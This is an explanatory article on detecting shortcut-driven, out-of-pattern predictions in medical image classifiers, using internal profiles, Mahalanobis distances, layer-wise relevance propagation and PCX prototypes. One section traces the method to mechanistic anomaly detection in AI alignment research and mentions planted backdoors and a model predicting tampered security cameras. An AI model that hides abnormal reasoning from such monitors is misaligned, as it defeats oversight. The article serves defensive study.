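# Detecting out-of-pattern reasoning in medical image classifiers from their internal mechanisms

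## Medical image classifiers, their shortcuts, and what can be read inside them

A medical image classifier is a program that assigns an image of a patient, such as a chest X-ray or a close-up photograph of a mole, to one of a fixed set of categories, usually diagnoses. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from many labelled images instead of following rules written by a programmer. Ordinary training does not require the network to use the signs of disease that a radiologist would use. The network can use any feature that correlates with the label, so it may reach a correct diagnosis from a tube in the patient's chest or a letter in the corner of the film. A feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not evidence of the disease is called a shortcut.

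Methods for detecting out-of-pattern reasoning try to catch such cases one prediction at a time. They record numbers from inside the network while it processes an image, compare them with the numbers from typical cases that received the same predicted class, and flag the prediction if the difference is large. The flag deserves a doctor's attention only if four conditions hold, and none of them is guaranteed. The numbers must capture how the network made the decision, the network must have decided the typical cases soundly, unusual computation must go along with unreliable predictions, and someone must be able to act on the warning.

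### From image to class score

*A Framework for Interpretability in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Wang, Karaman and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes image-level classification, which gives the whole image a single label, from tasks such as segmentation, which labels every pixel. Two network designs dominate image-level classification.

The older type is the convolutional neural network, a stack of layers made up of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds up the products, and puts the sum through a fixed function, which commonly replaces negative values with zero. The result is the unit's activation for that image. In a convolutional layer, each unit receives input from only a small window of the layer before it. The same weights apply at every position, so one set produces a grid of activations showing where in the image its pattern occurs. Early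 layers typically respond to edges and spots, and later layers combine these into larger patterns while the grid shrinks. VGG16, a standard network of this type, has 13 convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, in which every unit receives every output of the layer before. DenseNet-121, the network used for most of the chest X-ray results on shortcuts, is deeper but works on the same principle.

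A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, for instance 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and converts each patch into a list of numbers called a vector. There is usually one more vector for the image as a whole. Each layer contains several attention heads. For each vector, a head calculates how much weight to give each of the others and then brings in a weighted mixture of their information. This allows something in the left lung to affect the vector for a patch in the right lung. A small conventional network then processes each vector separately. The attention heads and the small network both add their results to the existing vector, and this running sum is called the residual stream.

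Either design ends by producing one raw number per class, called a logit. A standard formula, the softmax, turns logits into probabilities. With a logit of 2.0 for "pneumothorax" and 0.5 for "no pneumothorax", the probability of pneumothorax is e^2.0 / (e^2.0 + e^0.5), or about 0.82. Many chest X-ray networks instead convert each disease's logit separately, since a patient can have several diseases at once. The probability of the predicted class is the network's confidence.

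A confidence of 0.82 means an 82% chance of being right only if the network is calibrated, meaning that among all images given a probability p of disease, a fraction p have the disease. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six models that learn to match X-rays with the text of radiology reports, and all six appeared miscalibrated and overconfident. In three of them the probabilities bunched around 0.5, but two of those three still ranked patients acceptably, so a model can rank patients well without giving reliable probabilities. Ranking is usually measured by the AUROC (also written AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen image with a given disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.

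### Four documented shortcuts

The most thoroughly studied case concerns pneumothorax, in which air gets between the lung and the chest wall and the lung collapses. It is commonly treated with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out, so many X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" show patients already under treatment. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) had a radiologist review the errors of a DenseNet-121 on a public collection from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Cases without a drain were very common among the pneumothoraces the network missed. Its AUROC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The network therefore performs worse on the more dangerous cases, since an untreated pneumothorax can kill and a treated one is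 usually benign.

That result has held up in later work. Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, trained new networks on a different dataset, CheXpert, and obtained 0.85 on images with drains and 0.77 on images without. Five of the six models that Sourget and Restrepo's team tested also did better on images with drains. The drain is still a standard test case in 2026. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026), for example, builds training sets in which 75% of the pneumothorax cases have a drain.

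Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) found a smaller gap in *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*. They trained simple classifiers on top of the image-processing half of the MedCLIP model and measured 0.840 with drains against 0.812 without. This does not show that the newer model has mostly shed the shortcut, because the two comparisons used different groups of images. The earlier comparison on CheXpert set pneumothoraces with drains against images that had neither, so every image with a drain also had a pneumothorax. The group with drains in the MedCLIP comparison also contained thousands of images that had a drain but no pneumothorax, which made drains much less useful for the prediction. The labels for those images also came from another network, and Pedersen and colleagues found drains in three of the five images labelled "no drain" that they inspected by eye.

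Text markers are the second well-known example of a shortcut, from the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. Many early COVID-19 detectors used positive images from one source and negative images from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the disease perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a detector and found that it lost half its predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. They then swapped the laterality markers, the small letters that tell left from right, between a positive and a negative X-ray. This raised the detector's log odds of COVID-19 for the negative image by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. Swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size seldom had an effect that large. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites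 shortcut learning as a major reason why a review one year into the pandemic found no clinically viable radiology models, and adds that the problem is not confined to COVID-19.

In skin images, the shortcuts are objects that dermatologists place beside the mole or marks they draw around it. In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) used a public collection in which 46% of the benign images contained a coloured calibration patch and none of the malignant ones did. When they pasted a patch into malignant images that their network had classified correctly, it changed its answer to "benign" in 69.5% of cases. Some of this effect may be due to unfamiliarity, because a second network, trained on images without patches, still changed its answer in 33.5% of cases. Rulers can instead make a network classify benign moles as malignant.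 In an abstract on the Physician's Weekly website, Julia Winkler and colleagues report that four of the scale bars they superimposed on skin images reduced a melanoma network's specificity (the share of benign moles it correctly classifies as benign) to between 0% and 43.9%.

The shortcut in the last example is the hospital an X-ray came from, rather than any single visible object. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, pooled X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% of images carried a pneumonia label, with the NIH collection, where 1.2% did. A network could identify the hospital from the image in more than 99.9% of cases. Sorting images by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861 for pneumonia.

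### Why a good test score can hide a shortcut

Developers normally hold back part of their data for testing. If the test images come from the same hospitals as the training images, the shortcut works on both. Drains accompany pneumothorax about as often in the test set as in training, and a network that reaches the right answer by relying on them is still scored as correct.

The pneumonia study shows how much a shortcut can inflate a classifier's score. The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on new images from the pooled data, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. Recognizing the hospital doesn't help when all the images come from the same one, so these lower scores are closer to the network's real ability to detect pneumonia. Much of the difference came from telling the hospitals apart. On images from a third system, in Indiana, the network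 scored 0.815. Zech and colleagues also built training sets that differed only in how pneumonia was distributed between the two hospitals. Making pneumonia ten times as common at one hospital as at the other raised the score on the pooled data but did not improve it on the Indiana images.

Testing at another hospital helps, but DeGrave and colleagues point out that it can miss some shortcuts. Networks recognise a patient's sex, or whether the X-ray beam entered from the front or the back, nearly as well at a new hospital as at the old one. If such a cue is correlated with the disease at both hospitals, a network that relies on it will still score well on the external test. *Mask of Truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2025) tested networks on images with parts blacked out. Networks trained on full X-rays from the Spanish collection PadChest did better with the lungs removed than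 with only the lungs showing, for all five diseases. This is reasonable for an enlarged heart, since the heart lies outside the lung mask, but much harder to justify for pneumonia, which affects the lungs.

One could also measure performance separately with and without the suspected cue, as the drain studies did, but someone must first suspect the cue and label it. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinically relevant failures do not always follow the categories developers have on record, and the drain problem was discovered only because a radiologist looked at the errors.

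### What a saliency map shows

The most common way to try to see what a network used is a saliency map, an overlay on the original image in which bright areas mark the pixels that mattered most to the score. DeGrave's team computed theirs by blending a reference image step by step into the patient's image, summing how strongly the score changed with each pixel along the way, and averaging over many reference images. The maps highlighted laterality markers, image edges and shoulders, which led to the marker-swapping experiment. Saliency maps work well for an object in the corner of a film.

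However, a saliency map shows a location without giving the reason it matters. A bright patch over the lung might reflect an infection or the exposure setting of a particular scanner. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, object that most analyses of saliency maps go image by image and assume that a human can see the cue. Networks can tell a patient's sex from a brain scan, for instance, but clinicians generally cannot identify the features that make this possible, so a map of those features would mean little to the person inspecting it. Saliency maps also leave out the computation between the pixels and the score. Two X-rays could in principle give similar maps even though quite different units in the network produced the scores, and a single map doesn't show whether the network usually reaches that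 diagnosis in that way.

### Quantities inside the network

Methods that compare internal computation need a way to describe it. The simplest of several options is a layer's activations. For example, the last stage of DenseNet-121 before the class scores gives 1,024 numbers per image, and two images can be compared number by number.

A unit can activate strongly and still have little influence on the classifier's answer. For example, if one unit has an activation of 4.0 and a weight of 0.1 into the pneumothorax logit, it adds 0.4 to the logit, while a unit with an activation of 1.0 and a weight of 2 adds 2.0. A unit's relevance is the share of a class score attributed to it. For a unit that feeds directly into the logit, this is its activation times its weight. A unit in an earlier layer affects the score only through many later units, so computing its relevance requires a rule for dividing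 the score among units.

Both quantities describe units one at a time. A path is an image's route through the network, described layer by layer as a sequence of units or activation clusters. A circuit is a small part of the network's graph of components that is enough to reproduce a given behaviour, such as the filters or attention heads that turn the outline of a drain into a higher pneumothorax score. The layers a shortcut affects can depend on the type of shortcut. Pedersen and colleagues cite experiments with artificial shortcuts in which image-wide noise affected a network's early layers and a small red square affected its later ones. In their own data on drains, confidence separated positive from negative cases only from the 13th of 16 blocks onwards. But confidence also rose at that point for pneumothoraces without a drain, so the curve alone does not show that drains were responsible.

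All of these descriptions are complicated by a problem that Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of research on how networks compute their answers. Single units are often "polysemantic", meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, and attention heads have the same problem. If one unit responds both to drains and to the edges of ribs, its activation alone doesn't show which is present. One proposed remedy is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a few active features from a large dictionary, in the hope that each feature stands for one recognisable thing.

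### Measuring a warning score

Whichever description is used, the result is usually a single score for how unusual each image is. Researchers can evaluate this score with the AUROC too, but the meaning of "positive" changes. In failure detection, which ranks predictions by how likely they are to be wrong, the positive cases are the wrong predictions. An AUROC of 0.8 then means that a random wrong prediction gets a higher score than a random correct one 80% of the time.

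Many papers instead test whether a score picks out out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which are images of a kind absent from the training data. These papers often report FPR95 as well as AUROC. FPR95 is the percentage of OOD images that the system accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar images, so lower is better. For example, a system might give 20 familiar chest X-rays warning scores of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20, and ten OOD images scores of 9.5, 16.5, 17.5, 18.5 and six values above 20. The OOD image has the higher score in 180 of the 200 possible pairs of an OOD image and a familiar one, so the AUROC is 0.90. A threshold that accepts 95% of the familiar images accepts the 19 with scores up to 19. It also accepts four of the ten OOD images, so FPR95 is 40%.

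FPR95 here treats the familiar images as the positives, so a "false positive" is an OOD image that the system wrongly accepts. If the OOD images are the positives instead, the system must catch at least 95% of the ten OOD images, which means all ten. The threshold then has to drop below 9.5, and the system rejects 11 of the 20 familiar X-rays, a false positive rate of 55%. The AUROC is 0.90 under either convention, provided that one also reverses the direction of the score when switching.

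## What it means for a prediction's reasoning to be out of pattern

A prediction's reasoning is out of pattern if the internal computation behind it differs markedly from the computation behind typical predictions of the same class. "Reasoning" here is shorthand for that computation. Whether a computation is out of pattern depends on which cases it is compared with.

### The definition in numbers

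To turn the definition into a score, one starts with a classifier and the class k that it predicts for an image x. One then needs an internal profile φ(x), which is the set of numbers taken from inside the network that describes how it made this prediction, and a reference set R_k, the cases whose profiles define what is typical for class k. A distance d measures how far φ(x) lies from the profiles in R_k. If the distance exceeds a threshold t, the method raises a flag, a warning on that single prediction:

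flag x if d(φ(x), R_k) > t

In a simplified network, only two units contribute to the pneumothorax logit, one responding to the edge of a collapsed lung and the other to a drain. The profile consists of their two contributions. In the reference set, the lung-edge unit contributes 2.0 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the drain unit contributes 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.2. For a new X-ray, the contributions are 0.4 and 1.9. Their sum is 2.3, the same as the reference average, so the output looks normal, with a pneumothorax probability of 0.91. But the lung-edge contribution is 3.2 standard deviations below its average, and the drain contribution is 8 above. Combining these as √(3.2² + 8²) gives a distance of 8.6, compared with 0.8 for a case with contributions of 1.7 and 0.4. A threshold of 3 would flag the new X-ray but not the other case.

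This is the Mahalanobis distance for units that vary independently. The general formula is √((φ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ − μ)), where μ is the average profile in the reference set and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the units vary together. If two units usually fire together, a case in which only one fires gets a large distance, even if each value is unremarkable by itself.

### What each choice changes

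The choice of profile matters most, because a difference that the profile leaves out cannot show up in the distance. Two studies differ on how well the activations near the end of a network separate pneumothorax cases with drains from those without. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues clustered the pneumothorax cases in their test set by these activations, without using drain labels. In the cluster with few errors, 84% of the cases had a drain, compared with 17% in the cluster with many errors. The same procedure did not separate bone X-rays with metal hardware from the rest. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues found that pneumothorax cases with and without drains overlapped more in their networks' activations than scans with and without pneumothorax did. Many X-rays with different pneumothorax labels from one dataset also lay closer together than X-rays with the same label from different datasets, so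 a distance between such profiles may partly reflect which hospital an image came from.

The reference set can group cases by true label or by predicted label. Grouping by true label brings in the pneumothoraces that the network missed, whose profiles describe how it fails to reach the diagnosis. Grouping by predicted label instead brings in false alarms, which can be numerous. In Oakden-Rayner's study, 90% of positive predictions were right in the subgroup with drains, but only 60% were right in the subgroup without them. Keeping only the cases where the two labels agree removes both kinds of error, but a correct prediction can still rest on a drain. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, mix the two approaches. They build the reference set from the training images of each class, then measure how likely a new profile is under the class that the network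 predicts. The choice of label matters little if the network classifies nearly all of its training images correctly, and matters more if the reference cases come from new data on which it makes mistakes.

Reference cases can also be too easy. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) applies the Mahalanobis method to language models trained to answer correctly when a question contains the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contains Bob. The reference set contains only easy Alice questions, because trusted data may exist only for easy cases. The detector must then distinguish hard Bob questions from hard Alice questions, so it can't score well by detecting difficulty alone. A hospital might likewise have confirmed diagnoses mainly for clear-cut cases, and a difficult X-ray could then look unusual only because it is difficult.

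The distance can be a yes-or-no test instead of a smooth measure. *Into the Unknown* (2020) describes earlier monitors of this kind, which store a normal pattern for each class, such as which units have the highest values, or a "box" that covers the range of values seen in training. A strict box becomes hard to satisfy when there are many units. With 1,000 reference cases, an ordinary new case has a 2 in 1,001 chance of setting a new high or low for any one unit. Across 1,024 units that varied independently, the chance of at least one new high or low would be 87%. Real units are correlated, so the true figure would be lower, but a box over many units still needs some tolerance.

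Distances over many units have a related problem, since most of the units may be irrelevant to the difference that matters. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, used the Mahalanobis distance to detect unfamiliar images. Restricting it to the most useful directions improved the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But finding those directions required examples of the unfamiliar images, and someone looking for unknown shortcuts would have none. The best directions for one collection also made detection worse on others.

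The threshold determines how many cases are flagged. If developers choose it so that 95% of held-out reference cases score below it, it will flag about 5% of ordinary cases even when nothing is wrong with them.

### Origin in mechanistic anomaly detection

Mechanistic anomaly detection means flagging an output because the network produced it for abnormal reasons, without first working out a full account of the mechanism. Paul Christiano (2022) first stated the idea in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum dated 25 November 2022 that describes joint work with Mark Xu at the Alignment Research Center. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it has computed internally. Christiano, Eric Neyman and Xu gave the motivation in a paper from the same month, *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), where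 they argued that testing on held-out examples is a poor way of "identifying when a model is giving an answer for an unexpected reason".

ARC's example is a model that predicts what security cameras will show. In all the training cases, the cameras show a diamond in its vault because the diamond is there. In a new case the model predicts the same picture, but only because a robber will tamper with the cameras. ARC wants to explain why the model makes this prediction in the training cases, and then test whether that explanation also covers the new case. It is looking for outliers "in terms of how f handles x*", where f is the model together with some property of its output and x* is the new input.

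In the simplest setting that ARC considers, each occurrence of a behaviour has one of several separate reasons. Suppose that the edge of the lung accounts for 94% of a network's pneumothorax predictions on a reference set, an unusually deep lower corner of the lung (a genuine sign in patients lying on their backs) for 4%, and a chest drain for 2%. The developers don't know which reasons are bad, but they believe that bad ones account for less than 3% of cases. They therefore consider every combination of reasons that covers at least 97% of the predictions, and flag a new prediction if any of these combinations doesn't explain it. Edge and corner together cover 98%, so the method flags a prediction based on a drain. It doesn't flag one based on the deep corner, because edge and drain together cover only 96%. If the developers allow for 5% of bad cases, edge and drain also qualify, and the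 method starts flagging predictions based on the deep corner, even though it is a good reason and only rare.

In a comment under the post, Christiano gives two examples of an output that more than one mechanism can produce. A program that returns 1 if A or B is true can do so in two plainly different ways. A less obvious case is a test of whether xⁿ and x leave the same remainder when divided by n. Every prime n passes, but so do composite numbers called Carmichael numbers, the smallest of which is 561. In every example Christiano knew of, there was an efficient method for telling the mechanisms apart, but Christiano had no proof that this always holds and asked for counterexamples.

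Nobody can yet produce such explanations for a large network, so current methods instead measure similarity to trusted cases, for example by using an internal profile. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, describe a defender who receives a trained network without knowing how it was trained, plus a small trusted set on which the network is known to behave normally. The defender must decide whether each new output comes from the same mechanisms as the outputs on the trusted set. They test their method mainly on backdoors, hidden triggers that an attacker plants during training, because natural cases of abnormal processing are hard to obtain. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) concludes from its experiments on language models that current techniques may be adequate for low-stakes uses but probably need to improve for high-stakes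 ones.

ARC has also moved on, and a more recent post describes its plan to detect structure as training adds it to a model and use that structure to estimate how the model will behave. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano still sees no way to tell from a failing model's activations that something has gone wrong, and he thinks there is a less than 50% chance that finding good explanations is tractable.

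### Four things that are easily confused with it

Whether an image is out-of-distribution (OOD) depends only on the image and the training data, not on the network's computation. ARC's post notes that a model might behave anomalously on an innocuous input or normally on an outlier. Li and colleagues give a clear example of normal behaviour on an outlier. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network had not been trained to tell dogs from cats, so its internal features for the two overlapped heavily, and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. Dreyer and colleagues report a blurry image from an unrelated collection that a network classified as a "Windsor tie" with a fairly typical profile, since many of its training images of ties were also blurry.

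Li and colleagues conclude that feature-based OOD detection is misconceived because it measures whether an image's features are far from those seen in training, not whether the image comes from a different source. This criticism is less of a problem for out-of-pattern detection, which is meant to measure something inside the network. But it means that a good score on an OOD benchmark is weak evidence that a method detects unusual reasoning.

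A prediction can also be out of pattern without having low confidence. In the two-unit example, the prediction made from the drain had the same confidence as the average reference case, so confidence would not have revealed it. Confidence is not a reliable sign of unfamiliar images either. Li and colleagues found that ordinary photographs containing several objects produced much more uncertainty than other familiar images, and confidence-based scores separated these photographs from OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Across 14 networks, such scores had an average FPR95 above 60%, so they accepted most of the OOD images.

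Keenan and colleagues point out that one can often check whether an output is wrong by comparing it with a label, but no label records which mechanism produced the output. A network can make a mistake using its usual mechanism, for example when its lung-edge unit responds to a fold of skin as it would to the edge of a collapsed lung. It can also reach the right answer in an unusual way, as when it relies on a chest drain and the patient does have a pneumothorax.

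Shortcut use is the hardest to distinguish from out-of-pattern reasoning, because catching shortcuts is the main reason for wanting these methods. A computation is out of pattern if it is rare in the reference set, but whether a cue is a shortcut depends on medicine. A drain is a treatment and not a sign of disease, so a network that relies on it to detect disease is using a shortcut, however often it does so.

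### Hard cases

A few cases from the two-unit network show how these notions differ. The first and last rows of the table use the reference set described earlier, in which few patients had drains. The other two rows use a reference set in which most patients did, with an average lung-edge contribution of 0.7 (standard deviation 0.5) and an average drain contribution of 1.6 (standard deviation 0.4). The threshold is 3 in every row.

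| Prediction of pneumothorax | Drains in reference set | Lung edge | Drain | Logit | Distance | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made from a drain | Few | 0.4 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 8.6 | Yes |
| Made from a drain | Most | 0.4 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 1.0 | No |
| Made from the lung edge | Most | 2.1 | 0.2 | 2.3 | 4.5 | Yes |
| Uncertain, ordinary image | Few | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.3 | 3.7 | Yes |

A network can learn to use drains even if few of the positive training cases had one, because a rare cue can still be very informative. If 5% of the pneumothorax patients have a drain and almost nobody else does, a drain almost guarantees the label. The method is best suited to this case. The prediction is confident and may well be correct, but the network would probably make the same prediction for a patient whose lung had re-expanded and whose drain was still in place.

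When most of the positive cases had drains, the same X-ray with the same two contributions gets a distance of 1.0, and the method does not flag it. The method instead flags the prediction made from the lung edge, although that is the one based on the disease. This scenario is realistic, since 80% of the pneumothoraces in Oakden-Rayner's test set had a drain. However, the network in that study was less accurate on patients without drains, so flags on those patients would have marked less reliable predictions, even if some of them were based on better evidence. The unflagged predictions are more dangerous, because a doctor might take the absence of a warning as a sign that the network had based its prediction on the lung.

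Rare anatomy can also make sound reasoning out of pattern. Suppose a patient's heart lies on the right side of the chest, and a network correctly reports it as enlarged, using units that rarely contribute to that diagnosis. The computation is out of pattern by definition, so the flag is accurate, but the network has used real evidence and given the right answer. ARC's post discusses the same problem under the heading "Sometimes we want to do things for unusual reasons". If the training cases include no attempted thefts, a clever new defence of the diamond looks as abnormal as tampering with the cameras. Vaniver, a commenter on the forum, objected that important cases are typically like this, since a new cancer drug cannot cure anyone for the normal reason. ARC's tentative answer is to use two sensors and trace both readings back to a common cause. A good defence and an uneventful night both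 lead to a safe diamond, which causes both readings, whereas a robber has to tamper with each sensor separately. ARC had mostly put this idea aside by the time it published the post.

The uncertain case in the last row of the table is a different kind of false alarm. The lung edge provides about 87% of the logit, as in the average reference case, but the total is smaller. The network reasoned in the usual way from weak evidence. The method flags the case because the profile records the size of each contribution, so low confidence affects the distance. Dividing each contribution by the total would fix this example and still flag the first prediction in the table, where the lung edge provides only 17% of the logit. But the profile would then no longer show how strong the evidence was.

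### The argument for acting on a flag

The argument for reviewing a flagged prediction uses the four conditions named at the start as premises, and there is an obvious objection to each.

1. *The profile captures how the network made the decision.* A unit can be active without the decision depending on it. Sharkey and colleagues make a similar objection to current methods that break activations down into features: they identify which features are active, whereas the mechanisms lie in the network's weights.

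2. *The network decided the reference cases soundly.* Usually nobody has checked, and checking requires labels that few datasets have. For *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, the researchers had to train a separate network to label drains in most of their X-rays. It reached an AUROC of 0.84 on a test set of just 60 images, and they discarded all but its most confident labels.

3. *Departures from the pattern go with unreliable predictions.* Rare anatomy can produce a large departure and a correct answer, and the reverse also happens. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) warns that subtle differences in how an image was taken can make a network less accurate without setting off alarms based on distance.

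4. *Someone can act on the flag.* From a bare score, a radiologist learns neither what was unusual about the computation nor what the right diagnosis is. If the radiologist would have read the X-ray just as carefully anyway, the flag adds nothing except time.

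## Comparing how much each unit contributed

A profile made of activations includes things the network detects but hardly uses. If a patient has a pacemaker, units that respond to metal may fire strongly and make the image look unusual, even if they have almost no effect on the pneumothorax score. A profile made of relevances should avoid most of these false alarms. PCX and NERO both compare predictions by their relevances, so both need a rule for dividing a class score among the units that produced it.

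### Dividing a score among units

The usual rule is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015. It starts with the logit of one class, divides it among the units in the layer below, and then divides each of their shares among the units one layer further down. Suppose unit i has activation a_i and feeds unit j through weight w_ij. It supplies z_ij = a_i × w_ij, and the total input to unit j is z_j, the sum of everything it receives. If R_j is the relevance of unit j, the relevance of unit i is

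R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / z_j) × R_j

Each unit in the lower layer thus gets a share in proportion to what it supplied.

In a tiny example network, unit A responds to the edge of a collapsed lung and has an activation of 2.0, and unit B responds to a drain and has an activation of 1.0. Both feed units C and D. The weights into C are 0.5 from A and 1.0 from B, so C receives 1.0 + 1.0 = 2.0. The weights into D are 1.0 from A and −0.5 from B, so D receives 2.0 − 0.5 = 1.5. C and D feed the pneumothorax logit with weights of 1.0 and 0.4, so the logit is 2.0 + 0.6 = 2.6.

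In the backward pass, C has a relevance of 2.0 and D has 0.6. A and B each supplied half of C's input, so each gets 1.0 from C. From D, A gets (2.0 / 1.5) × 0.6 = 0.8 and B gets (−0.5 / 1.5) × 0.6 = −0.2. The totals are 1.8 for the lung edge and 0.8 for the drain, which add up to the logit of 2.6. In a real network, part of the relevance also goes to the bias terms, constants that the network adds to each unit's input.

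The basic rule becomes unstable when positive and negative inputs nearly cancel. If D received 1.00 and −0.99, the two fractions would be 100 and −99. The ε-rule prevents this by moving the denominator slightly away from zero. The z⁺-rule counts only positive inputs. In the tiny network, it would give all of D's relevance to A, for totals of 1.6 and 1.0 instead of 1.8 and 0.8. The same prediction can therefore have different relevance profiles under different rules.

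In networks that replace negative values with zero, the ε-rule gives nearly the same result as multiplying a unit's activation by its gradient, the rate at which the logit changes with that activation. In the example, A's gradient is 0.5 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.4 = 0.9, and multiplying it by A's activation of 2.0 again gives 1.8. Either calculation gives the relevances in all layers in one backward pass through the network. Dreyer and colleagues chose such methods over SHAP and LIME, two popular alternatives that have to run the network many times on altered inputs.

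### How PCX builds its prototypes

Dreyer's team first posted their method, Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX), in 2023. PCX analyzes a trained network without changing it. For every training image of a class, it uses LRP to calculate how much each channel in a chosen layer contributed to the score for that class. A channel is the grid of activations that one set of convolutional weights produces. PCX adds up the contributions across each grid to get one number per channel, so the last convolutional layer of VGG16 gives a profile of 512 numbers. The profile does not record where in the image a pattern occurred.

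PCX also divides each profile by the sum of its absolute values, so that each entry is a share of the decision. The uncertain but ordinary X-ray in the earlier table needed this kind of correction.

Next, PCX fits a Gaussian mixture to the profiles of each class. A Gaussian mixture describes a set of points as several overlapping clouds:

p_k(ν) = Σ_i λ_i × N(ν; μ_i, Σ_i)

Here ν is a profile and p_k is the density of class k's profiles around it. N is the normal distribution, μ_i is the centre of cloud i, Σ_i is its covariance matrix, and λ_i is the fraction of the class that belongs to cloud i. Each centre is a prototype. A class may need several prototypes, because the network can recognise it in more than one way. For example, a single prototype for the ImageNet class "fireboat" represented boats spraying water, and adding more gave boats that were not spraying a prototype of their own.

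For a new image, PCX computes the profile for the predicted class and that profile's log-likelihood, log p_k(ν). A low value means that few training images of that class had similar profiles. To explain a low value, PCX subtracts the nearest prototype from the profile. Large positive differences mark concepts that the network used more than usual, and large negative ones mark concepts it used less. Each concept here is a single channel, which a person can interpret by looking at the images where it was most relevant, cropped to the parts that mattered. This works less well if the channel responds to several unrelated things.

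### A worked example with two concepts

Suppose the class "pneumothorax" has one prototype, in which the pleural line (the visible edge of the collapsed lung) has a share of 0.60 and the drain has a share of 0.10. The rest is spread over other channels, which this example ignores. The two shares vary independently across the training images, with standard deviations of 0.10 and 0.05.

| Case | Pleural line | Drain | Differences from prototype | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
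|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.55 | 0.15 | −0.05, +0.05 | (−0.5)² + 1² = 1.25 |
| Drain-driven | 0.20 | 0.50 | −0.40, +0.40 | (−4)² + 8² = 80 |

If the shares follow a normal distribution, 95% of ordinary cases have a squared distance below 6.0, so the drain-driven case, at 80, is far outside the usual range. PCX would show that the network underused the pleural line and overused the drain. The two differences are equally large, but the drain accounts for 64 of the 80 because its share normally varies very little.

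The covariance matrix also helps detect unusual combinations of shares. If the two shares have a correlation of −0.6, one tends to be low when the other is high. A case with both shares one standard deviation above average then has a squared distance of 5, compared with 2 if the shares were independent. The squared distance of the drain-driven case falls from 80 to 65 because its low pleural share and high drain share fit this negative correlation.

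With a single prototype, the log-likelihood equals minus half the squared Mahalanobis distance plus a constant that depends on the class, so the two scores rank cases within a class identically. The constant can differ greatly between classes. If each of 512 channels has twice the standard deviation in one class as in another, the log-likelihood at the same distance is lower in the first class by 512 × ln 2, or about 355. A clinic using PCX would therefore need a separate threshold for each diagnosis.

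With several prototypes, rare strategies can come to count as normal. Suppose that 5% of the training cases form a second cloud centred on a pleural share of 0.15 and a drain share of 0.55, with the same standard deviations. The drain-driven case is now as close to this prototype as the ordinary case is to the first one. Its log-likelihood is only 2.9 lower than the ordinary case's, compared with 39.4 lower before. Something similar happened with the ImageNet class "carton". Dreyer's team found a group of outliers in which cats sat in cartons and the network used the cats as evidence for "carton", with high confidence. When they increased the number of prototypes, one of the new prototypes represented this group. The prototype for the class as a whole was no better, since its most relevant concept was a watermark. More prototypes improved outlier detection on average, but anyone who adds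 them should check what each new one represents.

### How PCX performed on everyday photographs

Dreyer and colleagues tested PCX on birds, animals and household objects. None of their data are medical.

Their most direct comparison of relevance with activation used families of similar animals from ImageNet, such as terriers or snakes. They fitted prototypes to eight classes from one family, then measured how well the log-likelihood separated new images of those classes from images of five other classes in the same family. They repeated this 49 times and averaged over the layers of each network. The table gives the AUROC in percent.

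| Profile made of | VGG16 | ResNet-18 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance, LRP with the ε-rule | 70.9 | 78.8 | 82.8 |
| Relevance, activation times gradient | 70.4 | 78.3 | 72.9 |
| Relevance, LRP with mixed rules | 65.6 | 73.3 | 68.2 |
| Average activation | 55.8 | 60.8 | 60.2 |
| Highest activation | 54.3 | 57.7 | 57.3 |

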